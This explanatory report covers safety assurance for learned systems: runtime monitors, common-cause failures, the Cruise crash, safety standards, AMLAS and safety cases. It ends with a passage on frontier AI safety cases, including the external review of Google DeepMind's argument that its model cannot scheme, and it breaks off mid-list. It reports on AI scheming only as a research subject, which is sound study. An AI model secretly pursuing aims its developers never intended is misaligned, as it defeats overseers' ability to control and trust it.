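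4. The shuttle stays where it is until it meets a fixed condition for moving again, such as a clearance from the control room.

The monitor doesn't need to distinguish a pedestrian from a bin, so engineers can write it as a short conventional program and check it thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach because they doubt that anyone can currently give strong assurance for the learned component.

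A monitor works best when it can check safety without interpreting the scene. For example, if an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. On a street, however, the monitor has to perceive obstacles. If it checks the planned path against the main software's map of the surroundings, it can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the map.

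Uber's car had a kind of independent monitor, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of the crash for federal investigators. Its system avoided the collision in seventeen and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Although these are a manufacturer's simulations of a single crash, they suggest that an ordinary safety feature, far simpler than Uber's software, could have saved a life.

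The US Air Force uses the same principle to protect human pilots. Its F-16 fighters carry software that calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, takes over at the last moment and pulls up. The Air Force credits the software with saving at least ten pilots.

Monitors can also cause harm. Suppose the shuttle's monitor brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 km, or 2,000 times a year across the fleet. If one in 500 of these stops injures a standing passenger, the monitor causes four injuries a year. Without it, the fleet would average only two harmful failures a year. The company would have to make false alarms much rarer, make the shuttles brake more gently or require passengers to sit.

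The main software must also take the monitor's behavior into account. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes.

### One cause that defeats both

The shuttles' main software has one harmful failure per million kilometres, or 100 per 100 million km. Suppose the new monitor misses 1 in 100 of these failures. If the two fail independently, harmful failures fall to one per 100 million km. But if a tenth of the main software's failures have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, the monitor misses all ten of those and 1% of the other ninety. The total is then 10.9 per 100 million km, about eleven times the independent figure.

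| Design | Harmful failures per 100 million km | Average time between them for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 6 months |
| Monitor that fails independently | 1 | 50 years |
| A tenth of failures defeat both | 10.9 | 4.6 years |
| The same, but the monitor misses only 1 in 1,000 of the other failures | 10.1 | 5 years |

The monitor still prevents 89% of the harm, so it is well worth installing. But making it ten times better at catching failures the two systems don't share would hardly reduce the remaining harm. The company would do better to look for what the systems have in common, because halving their shared failures would nearly halve the remaining harm.

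A single cause can make both a system and the monitor that checks it fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Mud can cover a camera and a laser scanner on the same bumper, and a dark coat reflects little light to either. Both systems may depend on the same battery, map or clock, and the teams that built them may both assume that pedestrians walk upright. Giving the monitor radar and its own power supply removes some of these causes.

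For hardware, IEC 61508 has long given engineers a way to estimate the proportion of failures that are shared, called the beta factor. According to IEC, the next edition of the standard's hardware part adds requirements on common-cause failures. The proportion is much harder to estimate for learned software. By the rule of three, the company would have to observe about thirty failures of the main software, with the monitor working each time, to show that the proportion is below a tenth. At two failures a year, that would take fifteen years. The company can stage failures with dummies on a test track much sooner, but only those that somebody has thought of.

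### Layers of defence

No single safeguard is good enough, so engineers arrange several in layers. The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. When one fault disables more than one layer, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear power stations layer their safety systems. A control system runs the plant. If conditions approach a limit, a limitation system intervenes to keep the plant operating. If they cross a safety limit, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers hold the shutdown system to the strictest standard and don't rely on the limitation system to guarantee safety. They use the limitation system to make emergency shutdowns rare, because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

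A shuttle could have similar layers. The main software drives, and a second learned system, with its own sensors, looks only for obstacles and slows the shuttle early. A simple emergency brake acts if both fail, and the remote operator is the last layer. The second system might be no more trustworthy than the first, but it would spare passengers many emergency stops, which makes it easier to set the emergency brake cautiously. Each extra layer also adds complexity and new ways to fail, so a company shouldn't simply add as many as it can afford.

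### Safe states and the Cruise crash

When a safeguard intervenes, it should bring the system to a safe state. A shuttle can usually stop safely at the kerb, but not on a railway crossing or across the entrance to a fire station. Designers of driverless cars call the equivalent state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk.

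The difference mattered in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A woman was crossing a road against the pedestrian signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at 21.7 mph and drove off. The impact sent her into the path of an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed what happened from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

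| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the taxi's lane. The taxi speeds up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph, because its software predicts that she will be clear in time. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided her. |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends the commands to brake and steer. |
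| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The taxi stopped for a twentieth of a second. Its software then treated the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed it to leave the traffic lane after that kind of collision. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. It stopped again only because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras had her legs in view throughout.

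Stopping was the right response after the Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian, but pulling over made her injuries much worse. The investigation didn't explain why Cruise had chosen to have its cars pull over after a side impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that it may have been a response to complaints about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic. Pulling over makes sense for a stalled car, but it was dangerous after a collision. Koopman recommends that a vehicle not move after a crash until someone has established where every pedestrian is, including underneath it. Waiting would block a lane for a few minutes and might leave the car in danger on a fast road, so designers need different safe states for different situations and a cautious default when the software can't tell which applies.

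Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman argues that it is quite foreseeable for a collision to throw a pedestrian into another lane. Even without predicting this particular sequence, the designers could have asked what the taxi should do if it had just hit something and lost track of a person nearby.

Cruise then made matters worse by hiding part of what happened. More than a hundred employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials the next day. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, employees also left the dragging out of their spoken summary to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. They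 tried to show a video that included it, but that part didn't play. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but omitted the dragging from its written report and did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In November 2024, Cruise admitted providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that defers prosecution for three years. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports a further $112,500 fine from the state's utilities regulator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

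### Which standard covers which kind of failure

The investigators found no fault in the taxi's hardware or software. The taxi had worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. Standards for road vehicles treat inadequate design as a separate problem from malfunctions.

ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 address malfunctions, such as a loose camera cable. They require engineers to analyse hazards, write safety requirements, design and test the system to meet them, and control every later change. How strictly engineers must do this depends on the integrity level.

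Engineers who follow ISO 21448, published in 2022, sort situations by whether they are dangerous and whether anyone knows about them. They redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with the known dangers, and search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. The Cruise crash involved a situation the company hadn't dealt with in this way.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers learned components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which experts can issue faster than a full standard. The shuttle company would have to turn "must not hit pedestrians" into requirements for the detector and its training data. For example, if a tenth of the driving takes place at dusk, the training data must include enough pedestrians at dusk. The company would then have to analyse the remaining errors and argue that they are acceptable. UL 4600, an American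 standard, covers the safety case that brings all this evidence together.

Outside the car industry, the rules for learned components are less settled. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, was not written for them. It mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against this use at levels 2 to 4. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

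The new edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI into three technology classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and check under existing standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet. The draft described in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, applies to class I, and to class II if engineers also follow ISO/IEC TS 22440. That rule omits class III, although the draft of the software part, in *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, lists all three classes. Whether the standard covers a pedestrian detector could therefore depend on the detector's class.

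TS 22440 will replace ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). That technical report gives guidance, rather than requirements, on AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government summary, still listed TS 22440 as under development. According to ISO/IEC, comments on a committee draft of one part closed in April. Unless the work speeds up, the new IEC 61508 will refer engineers to requirements that don't yet exist.

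Learned components pose a particular difficulty for aviation's software standards. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to requirements, but nobody can say which requirement a single number in a neural network serves. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work on a joint process for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. They limited its first edition to components that stop learning before they enter service. The European aviation regulator published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed its first detailed rules in November 2025. For unmanned aircraft, an industry guideline called F3269 instead endorses guarding complex software with a monitor that engineers can check by conventional means, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

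### The EU's harmonised standards

If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its high-risk AI system meets the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the first of these standards in 2023. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It specifies how providers should set up a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, control over a system's life cycle, documentation and consistent development. A company could meet the standard with a poor detector if it managed and documented the work properly.

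CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) includes a section on the order of preference among controls. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the acceptable level, so two companies could follow it and accept very different rates of injury. Germany's public consultation on the draft ended on 11 November 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body.

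To save time, the standards bodies may publish a text without a formal vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says they would then address comments in the next version. Companies would get guidance sooner, but some would gain the legal presumption from a text with known flaws.

### How much emergency braking helps

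The best evidence for any of these measures comes from automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared US cars that had collision warning, with or without automatic braking, to similar cars that had neither. Cars with only the warning had 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those that also braked automatically had 50% fewer. This fits the order of preference, since automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's reaction.

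The results for pedestrians are weaker. Cicchino found in 2022 that cars with pedestrian detection had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The study found no sign of a benefit in the dark on unlit roads, when the car was turning, or where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. A larger study in 2025, which pooled data from carmakers and NHTSA, found only 9% fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Tests by the American Automobile Association, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, found that emergency braking did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions.

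These studies didn't assign cars at random, and people who choose safety features may drive more carefully. But a halving of the crashes the system targets is too large and consistent to dismiss.

The shuttle company can't apply the figure directly to its own fleet. Emergency braking in ordinary cars mostly protects against human inattention, which is nearly independent of whether the radar detects the car ahead. On a shuttle, the monitor must catch the errors of another machine, and darkness may cause both to fail. The lack of benefit on unlit roads is a concern because the company's main problem is dusk.

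### Whether process standards reduce accidents

A standard such as IEC 61508 mostly prescribes how engineers work, so researchers can't apply it to some cars and not others. Most companies in an industry adopt a standard at about the same time, often while also buying better sensors and training their staff. Those that adopt it early may have been more careful to begin with. Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose ten towns each ran a fleet like this one, and five of them followed a standard that cut harmful failures by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 a year per fleet. Researchers would need about 22 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

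Aviation has strict standards and an excellent safety record, which supporters of such standards cite in their favor. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that record good evidence for aviation's methods as a whole. But it doesn't show how much the software standard contributes, because aviation also relies on trained crews, duplicated equipment and independent accident investigators.

In 2003 Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence research company, described one attempt to isolate that contribution, a re-examination of aircraft software that had already been certified. Software at the strictest level of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, did not have noticeably fewer defects than software one level below. However, the two levels share nearly all their objectives, so this doesn't mean that developers would do equally well with no standard.

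Accident investigations show where standards might help. HSE analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and traced 44% of them mainly to inadequate specifications. Another 21% came from changes made after the system entered service, and only 15% from design and implementation. These findings support the emphasis that standards put on hazard analysis and control of changes, but they don't show that following standards prevents accidents, because HSE had no comparison group of systems without incidents.

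The standards for learned components have almost no track record, since the oldest described here appeared in 2024. Accident statistics would take decades to accumulate, but researchers could test individual practices much sooner. They could give twenty teams the same detector with faults planted in its training data, ask half to follow ISO/PAS 8800, and count how many faults each group finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and the teams would know they were being watched. Even so, companies would learn, before spending millions on the required work, whether it finds dangerous errors.

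## Safety cases

The shuttle company now has a hazard analysis, test records for its pedestrian detector, a runtime monitor and a list of the conditions in which its shuttles may drive. A safety case is the argument that these together show the fleet is safe enough to carry passengers, which none of them shows alone.

### Windscale and Piper Alpha

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move from detailed rules to goals. The regulator sets how safe a plant must be, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to show how it will meet that standard. The approach suits industries that change quickly, because detailed rules soon fall behind the technology.

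The offshore oil industry also adopted safety cases after a disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, and killed 167 people. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World U.K. safety cases* reports a regulator's view that the platform's managers had never systematically assessed whether an explosion could rupture the gas risers, the large pipes whose failure caused the fire. The law hadn't required them to. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was to require operators to submit a safety case for every installation. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE.

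Britain adopted safety cases for railways after fatal accidents in 1987 and 1988, and for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shuttle avoids pedestrians". Evidence is facts that people can check, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. In an example by Koopman (2021), a vehicle avoids pedestrians because it detects them, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it can't steer around them. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence.

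Every claim also has a context, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to hold, including the routes, speeds and software version. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. Engineers often draw the structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that GSN has separate symbols for contexts, assumptions and justifications, so a reader can see what the company has taken for granted.

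A compliance checklist records that a company did what a standard requires. The company could tick "tested in low light" for a self-driving shuttle after a test with only two people, both in white coats that are easy to see. A test report records what happened, for instance that the shuttle stopped for 300 dummies out of 300. In a safety case, the company must also explain why that result is a good reason to let the shuttle drive past a school.

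### A small safety case for the shuttles

The top of the shuttle company's case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The fleet is safe enough to carry passengers |
| Context | Fifty shuttles on the present routes, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h, with the present software |
| Argument | The company has identified the hazards and reduced the risk from each to an acceptable level |
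| Hazard A | A shuttle keeps driving because it has not recognised a person ahead |
| Hazard B | The doors open while the shuttle is moving |
| Hazard C | A shuttle moves off after a collision with someone underneath it |
| Hazard D | A stopped shuttle blocks an ambulance |

The argument fails if the list leaves out a serious hazard. The company therefore also needs to argue that the list is complete enough, with evidence about who took part in the hazard analysis and which past accidents they compared the list with.

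For hazard A, the company claims that the shuttles will have fewer than two harmful failures per 100 million km, or one in 25 years for this fleet. Two smaller claims support this:

- The detector dangerously misses a person at most once per million km. In 3 million km of driving with attendants on board, it never did so.
- The runtime monitor stops the shuttle in at least 99 out of 100 such cases. On a test track, engineers staged 300 misses and the monitor caught them all.

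By the rule of three, each set of results supports its claim with 95% confidence. The company then multiplies the two figures to get one harmful failure per 100 million km, which is well within its target.

An engineer raises a defeater. All 300 track tests took place in dry weather, and heavy rain could make the detector and the monitor fail together by blurring the cameras and leaving a film of water over the monitor's radar. If a tenth of the detector's misses happen in heavy rain, and the monitor fails in all of those cases, the rate is again 10.9 harmful failures per 100 million km and the claim is false.

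The company could answer by repeating the test under sprinklers. Suppose the monitor then misses nine dummies out of ten. The engineer was right, so the company uses minibuses in heavy rain and adds this limit to the context. The remaining failures come to about one per 100 million km, so the claim holds again, though for a more limited service than the company had planned.

The context stated in a safety case should also include the specific place where the system will be used. The *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, allows developers to design a vehicle for a general type of road but requires them to define the actual routes or areas of each deployment, because parts of the safety case depend on the location. For example, a shuttle that is safe in one town may not be safe in another where parked vans hide the crossings.

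### Extending the argument to the learned component

The 3 million km of driving show how often the detector failed, but not why anyone should expect it to keep working. The University of York's AMLAS method provides that part of the argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces a section of the safety case.

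Engineers begin with what the vehicle needs from the component. In the guidance's example, a car's detector must identify and correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. The detector can meet a lower standard if the vehicle also has a conventional obstacle sensor or a human supervisor. If it relies on a supervisor, engineers must allow for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

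In the second stage, they turn this into measurable requirements. The box the software draws around a pedestrian might have to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. The detector might have to recognise people in any pose, across a stated range of lighting, with an accuracy of at least 93%. Such a detector could still be wrong in one image in fourteen, so somebody has to justify why 93% is enough.

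The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced:

- **Relevance.** Images should come from a camera at the height where the vehicle will carry it.
- **Completeness.** For a road-sign detector, 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Few teams can collect them all, so they must find the gaps and explain why these don't make the system unsafe.
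- **Accuracy.** In one study of eye disease, a model made 30% fewer errors when its labels came from specialists who had discussed their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.
- **Balance.** In the data for a DeepMind model that predicted kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men, so its overall accuracy said little about how well it would work for women.

In the fourth stage, developers train the model, test it on data they have set aside and record their main decisions. In the fifth, other people test it on images that the developers have never seen and that are chosen to make it fail. If developers could see these images, they might adjust the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying weakness. Mathematicians can also prove some properties of a model, such as that its answer won't change if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point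 out that such a proof is little evidence of how well the model works in rain.

In the last stage, deployment, engineers list the assumptions behind the earlier results, such as good light, and make the vehicle check them while it drives. They also design the vehicle to tolerate errors. In one example, a detector is right in only 80% of images, so the vehicle uses the majority result from several consecutive images. If the errors were independent, the majority result from five images would be right 94% of the time. But consecutive images are similar, so a detector that misses a person in a dark coat in one image may well miss them in all five.

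AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk and the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so a mistake in either would affect all six stages. It is mainly for models that stop learning before they enter service, and Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with large language models. They report that teams have used it in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. That shows the method is practical but isn't evidence that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

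### UL 4600 and the cases of driverless-car companies

UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the third edition added driverless trucks. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the text of that edition, also covers maintenance and people who interact with a vehicle without operating it. The standard contains long lists of prompts for developers to consider, many based on past mistakes. A list like this might have led Cruise's engineers to ask what their taxi should do if a pedestrian was underneath it.

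Underwriters Laboratories, which issued ANSI/UL 4600, set no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both conform while accepting quite different rates of injury, provided each had argued for its own rate. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written in 2021 by one of the standard's main contributors, describes it as a framework into which standards such as ISO 26262 fit. It also says that a company needs an independent assessor, who may be an employee, and doesn't have to show its safety case to the public. The second edition of the standard gave the assessor a more substantial role.

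Several companies have published the outline of a safety case. Uber's self-driving division did so in 2019, the year after the fatal crash in Tempe. Aurora, a driverless-truck company that later bought the division, published its own in 2021. Aurora's top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It supports this with claims that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving, and withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Waymo described its approach in 2023. These documents explain each company's reasoning but leave out most of the evidence.

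Aurora declared its safety case complete for the road between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 and began making deliveries with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, it put an observer back in that seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its trucks were safe without the observer. Outsiders couldn't tell which company was right because the published outline of the safety case doesn't include the results that would settle the question.

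### The BIG argument and reusable templates

AMLAS covers one component, and UL 4600 covers a vehicle and the organisation behind it. Habli and colleagues' Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument also covers whether using the system is fair. Its top-level claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed. The next level concerns the safety of the whole system, including its users and surroundings. The level below that covers individual models, with AMLAS for those built for one purpose and a separate branch for general-purpose models such as chatbots.

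For the fairness claim, Habli and colleagues want developers to rule out unacceptable combinations of roles, such as a group that bears risk and gets no benefit. In the shuttles' town, a child who walks across the route twice a day but never rides could be in such a group. The company could answer that its shuttles replace more dangerous minibuses, but that answer works only if the child's own risk has fallen too.

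A system-level example is a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. The engineers identified two hazards: fire crews might miss a real fire or respond to one that doesn't exist. For the first, they required the system to identify 95% of the fires in its images, locate each within 200 metres and alert crews within three hours of its start. For the second, they limited false alarms to the rate of the existing service, about 52 a month. The fairness level has no requirements this precise, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements.

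*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) provides reusable templates for safety cases. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and combines them into patterns for problems that older safety cases rarely faced. For example, the supplier of a language model may update it without telling the company that uses it. There may also be no correct answer to test against, so developers can claim only that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody certified the older system either. The shuttle company would have this problem if it compared its fleet with the minibuses, whose safety nobody had formally assessed.

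Templates save work and make omissions less likely, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. For example, multiplying the failure rates of a detector and a monitor would look reasonable in a template, and another company might copy the calculation without checking whether rain could make both fail at once in its own system.

### The Nimrod review

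On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during refuelling in the air and reached a hot pipe. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an official inquiry, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. About 40% of the hazards in the safety case were still open and about 30% were unclassified.

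Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". His review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people who wrote the case already believed its conclusion, so they treated it as paperwork. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because engineers had added the air-to-air refuelling equipment long after the aircraft entered service.

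In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults of military safety cases at the time, including excessive length, obscure language, audits that checked only the process, and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. A shuttle company would make the same mistakes if it hired consultants to write a 2,000-page safety case and never asked its control-room staff what goes wrong on busy, wet evenings.

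Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of the Nimrod aircraft, but Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He made that judgement in hindsight, knowing which hazard to look for. The Nimrod's safety case shows why a badly written one can be worse than none, since it reassured people who might otherwise have kept looking for hazards.

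Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of reassurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. A more practical remedy, which Leveson has long recommended, is to have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe. On the shuttle project, one team could write the case and another could receive a bonus for each defeater that forced a change.

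The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects more broadly that writing safety cases distorts people's thinking, and he thinks AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. But a team that must conclude "safe enough" has a reason to interpret evidence favorably, even if it collects it well. Managers can reduce that pressure by accepting "not yet safe enough" as a conclusion.

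### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator may want to know how confident it can be in the top claim. Suppose the shuttle company's case rests on ten smaller claims, and the company is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all ten claims are true is about 60%. If one shared mistake would make them all false, the chance could be as high as 95%. If at most one of them can be false at a time, it is 50%. To know which figure applies, the company would have to know how its doubts are related, and it usually doesn't. None of these figures accounts for hazards that nobody put on the list.

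Researchers have proposed many ways of calculating confidence in a safety case. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that these methods can give implausible results, and that their inventors had usually tested them on little more than an illustrative example. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, also found confidence hard to quantify when they assessed a safety case by Google DeepMind. Two reviewers compared how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The exercise helped them think, but they used words such as "weak" and "moderate" instead of publishing figures, because their estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

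The company can give figures for what its tests measure and list the doubts it can't quantify next to them. A single percentage for the whole case would mostly hide those doubts, but leaving out numbers entirely would discard information. For example, the 300 staged misses support a definite upper limit on how often the monitor fails in dry weather, and replacing that limit with "strong evidence" would make the claim harder to challenge.

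### Who should write the case

The company that writes a safety case usually earns money if the system is approved. Regulators accept this conflict of interest because the company knows its system best, and because writing the case should make the company think about the dangers. If a consultant writes the case instead, the company's engineers may never read it.

Independent review is the usual remedy, but it doesn't always work. It failed for the Nimrod safety case, which had an independent adviser. Under UL 4600, the assessor can be a colleague of the people who wrote the case. A reviewer needs access to the evidence, enough time, and the power to delay a launch, and few reviewers of AI systems have all three. Barrett and colleagues had almost no contact with Google DeepMind during their review. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, which was enough to find serious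 gaps in one published case but not to check the company's internal evidence.

A town could solve part of the problem by hiring the reviewer itself and charging the shuttle company, so that the reviewer depends on the town, not the company, for future work. This wouldn't help if the town had already promised voters that the shuttles would run by spring.

### Whether safety cases have reduced accidents

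Offshore oil should provide the best evidence, since Britain introduced safety cases there on a known date after a known disaster. They clearly had some effect on the platforms. In the Oil & Gas Journal report, the head of HSE's offshore safety division said that many of Britain's 216 installations had needed drastic changes to protect crews from fire and explosions. Better protection probably makes deaths less likely, but HSE was not an independent source, since it administered the regime, and changes to platforms don't establish whether accidents became less frequent.

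British waters have had no platform fire comparable to Piper Alpha since 1988, but this is only weak evidence that safety cases work. If such disasters happened on average once every 20 years without safety cases and once every 40 years with them, the chance of having none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect would be about 19% without safety cases and 44% with them. This record is therefore only a little over twice as likely if safety cases halve the risk as if they do nothing.

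Counting smaller accidents would give more data, but it would still be hard to isolate the effect of safety cases by comparing the years before and after 1993. Platforms also got new equipment, a new regulator and more cautious managers, and any of these could have reduced accidents. Comparing countries isn't much easier. The United States had no safety-case regime offshore when the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. Australia did have one when its Montara well blew out in 2009, although nobody died and a different authority supervised the well.

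Supporters of safety cases sometimes cite their popularity as evidence of their value. *Safety cases*, a paper on the successes and failures of safety case regimes, suggests that their spread to new industries is some indication of their worth. The spread shows that regulators find them useful or reassuring, but governments also adopt popular measures that don't work, particularly after a disaster. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that robust evidence is lacking and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible.

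On this evidence, safety cases probably help when they lead a company to find and remove hazards, as they apparently did on the British platforms. The number of accidents they prevent is unknown. To learn more, researchers could plant ten faults in a shuttle design and have forty engineers review it, half of them with a safety case and half with only the test reports and the hazard list. The researchers could then count how many faults each group found and how often a well-written case persuaded its readers to overlook one.

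### Safety cases for frontier models

Since 2024, AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have been adapting safety cases to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that this work uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the method.

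Feakins and colleagues object mainly that developers of frontier models build a model first and then look for reasons to release it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one test among many. A typical frontier safety case instead argues that the finished model did nothing dangerous in tests. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training, continue until the model is retired, and include evidence about, for instance, the choice of training data. They also found a published example that gave evidence for its claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

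AI developers can fairly answer that they have less control over their product than an engine maker has over an engine. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so no argument written beforehand could cover them. This explains why safety cases for frontier models rely so heavily on testing, but it doesn't justify leaving out the decisions that developers do control. Habli, who helped write the critique, also helped write AMLAS and the BIG argument, so the critics have an interest in the methods they recommend. The comparison with aviation is still fair, because the AI companies themselves cite aviation's use of safety cases as a reason to adopt them.

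Barrett and colleagues tested one frontier case in detail. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers never intended. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit. Measured against ordinary safety engineering, however, it lacked several basic elements:

- **A definition of the system.** The case didn't say whether "the model" included the tools, memory and filters that would surround it in use.
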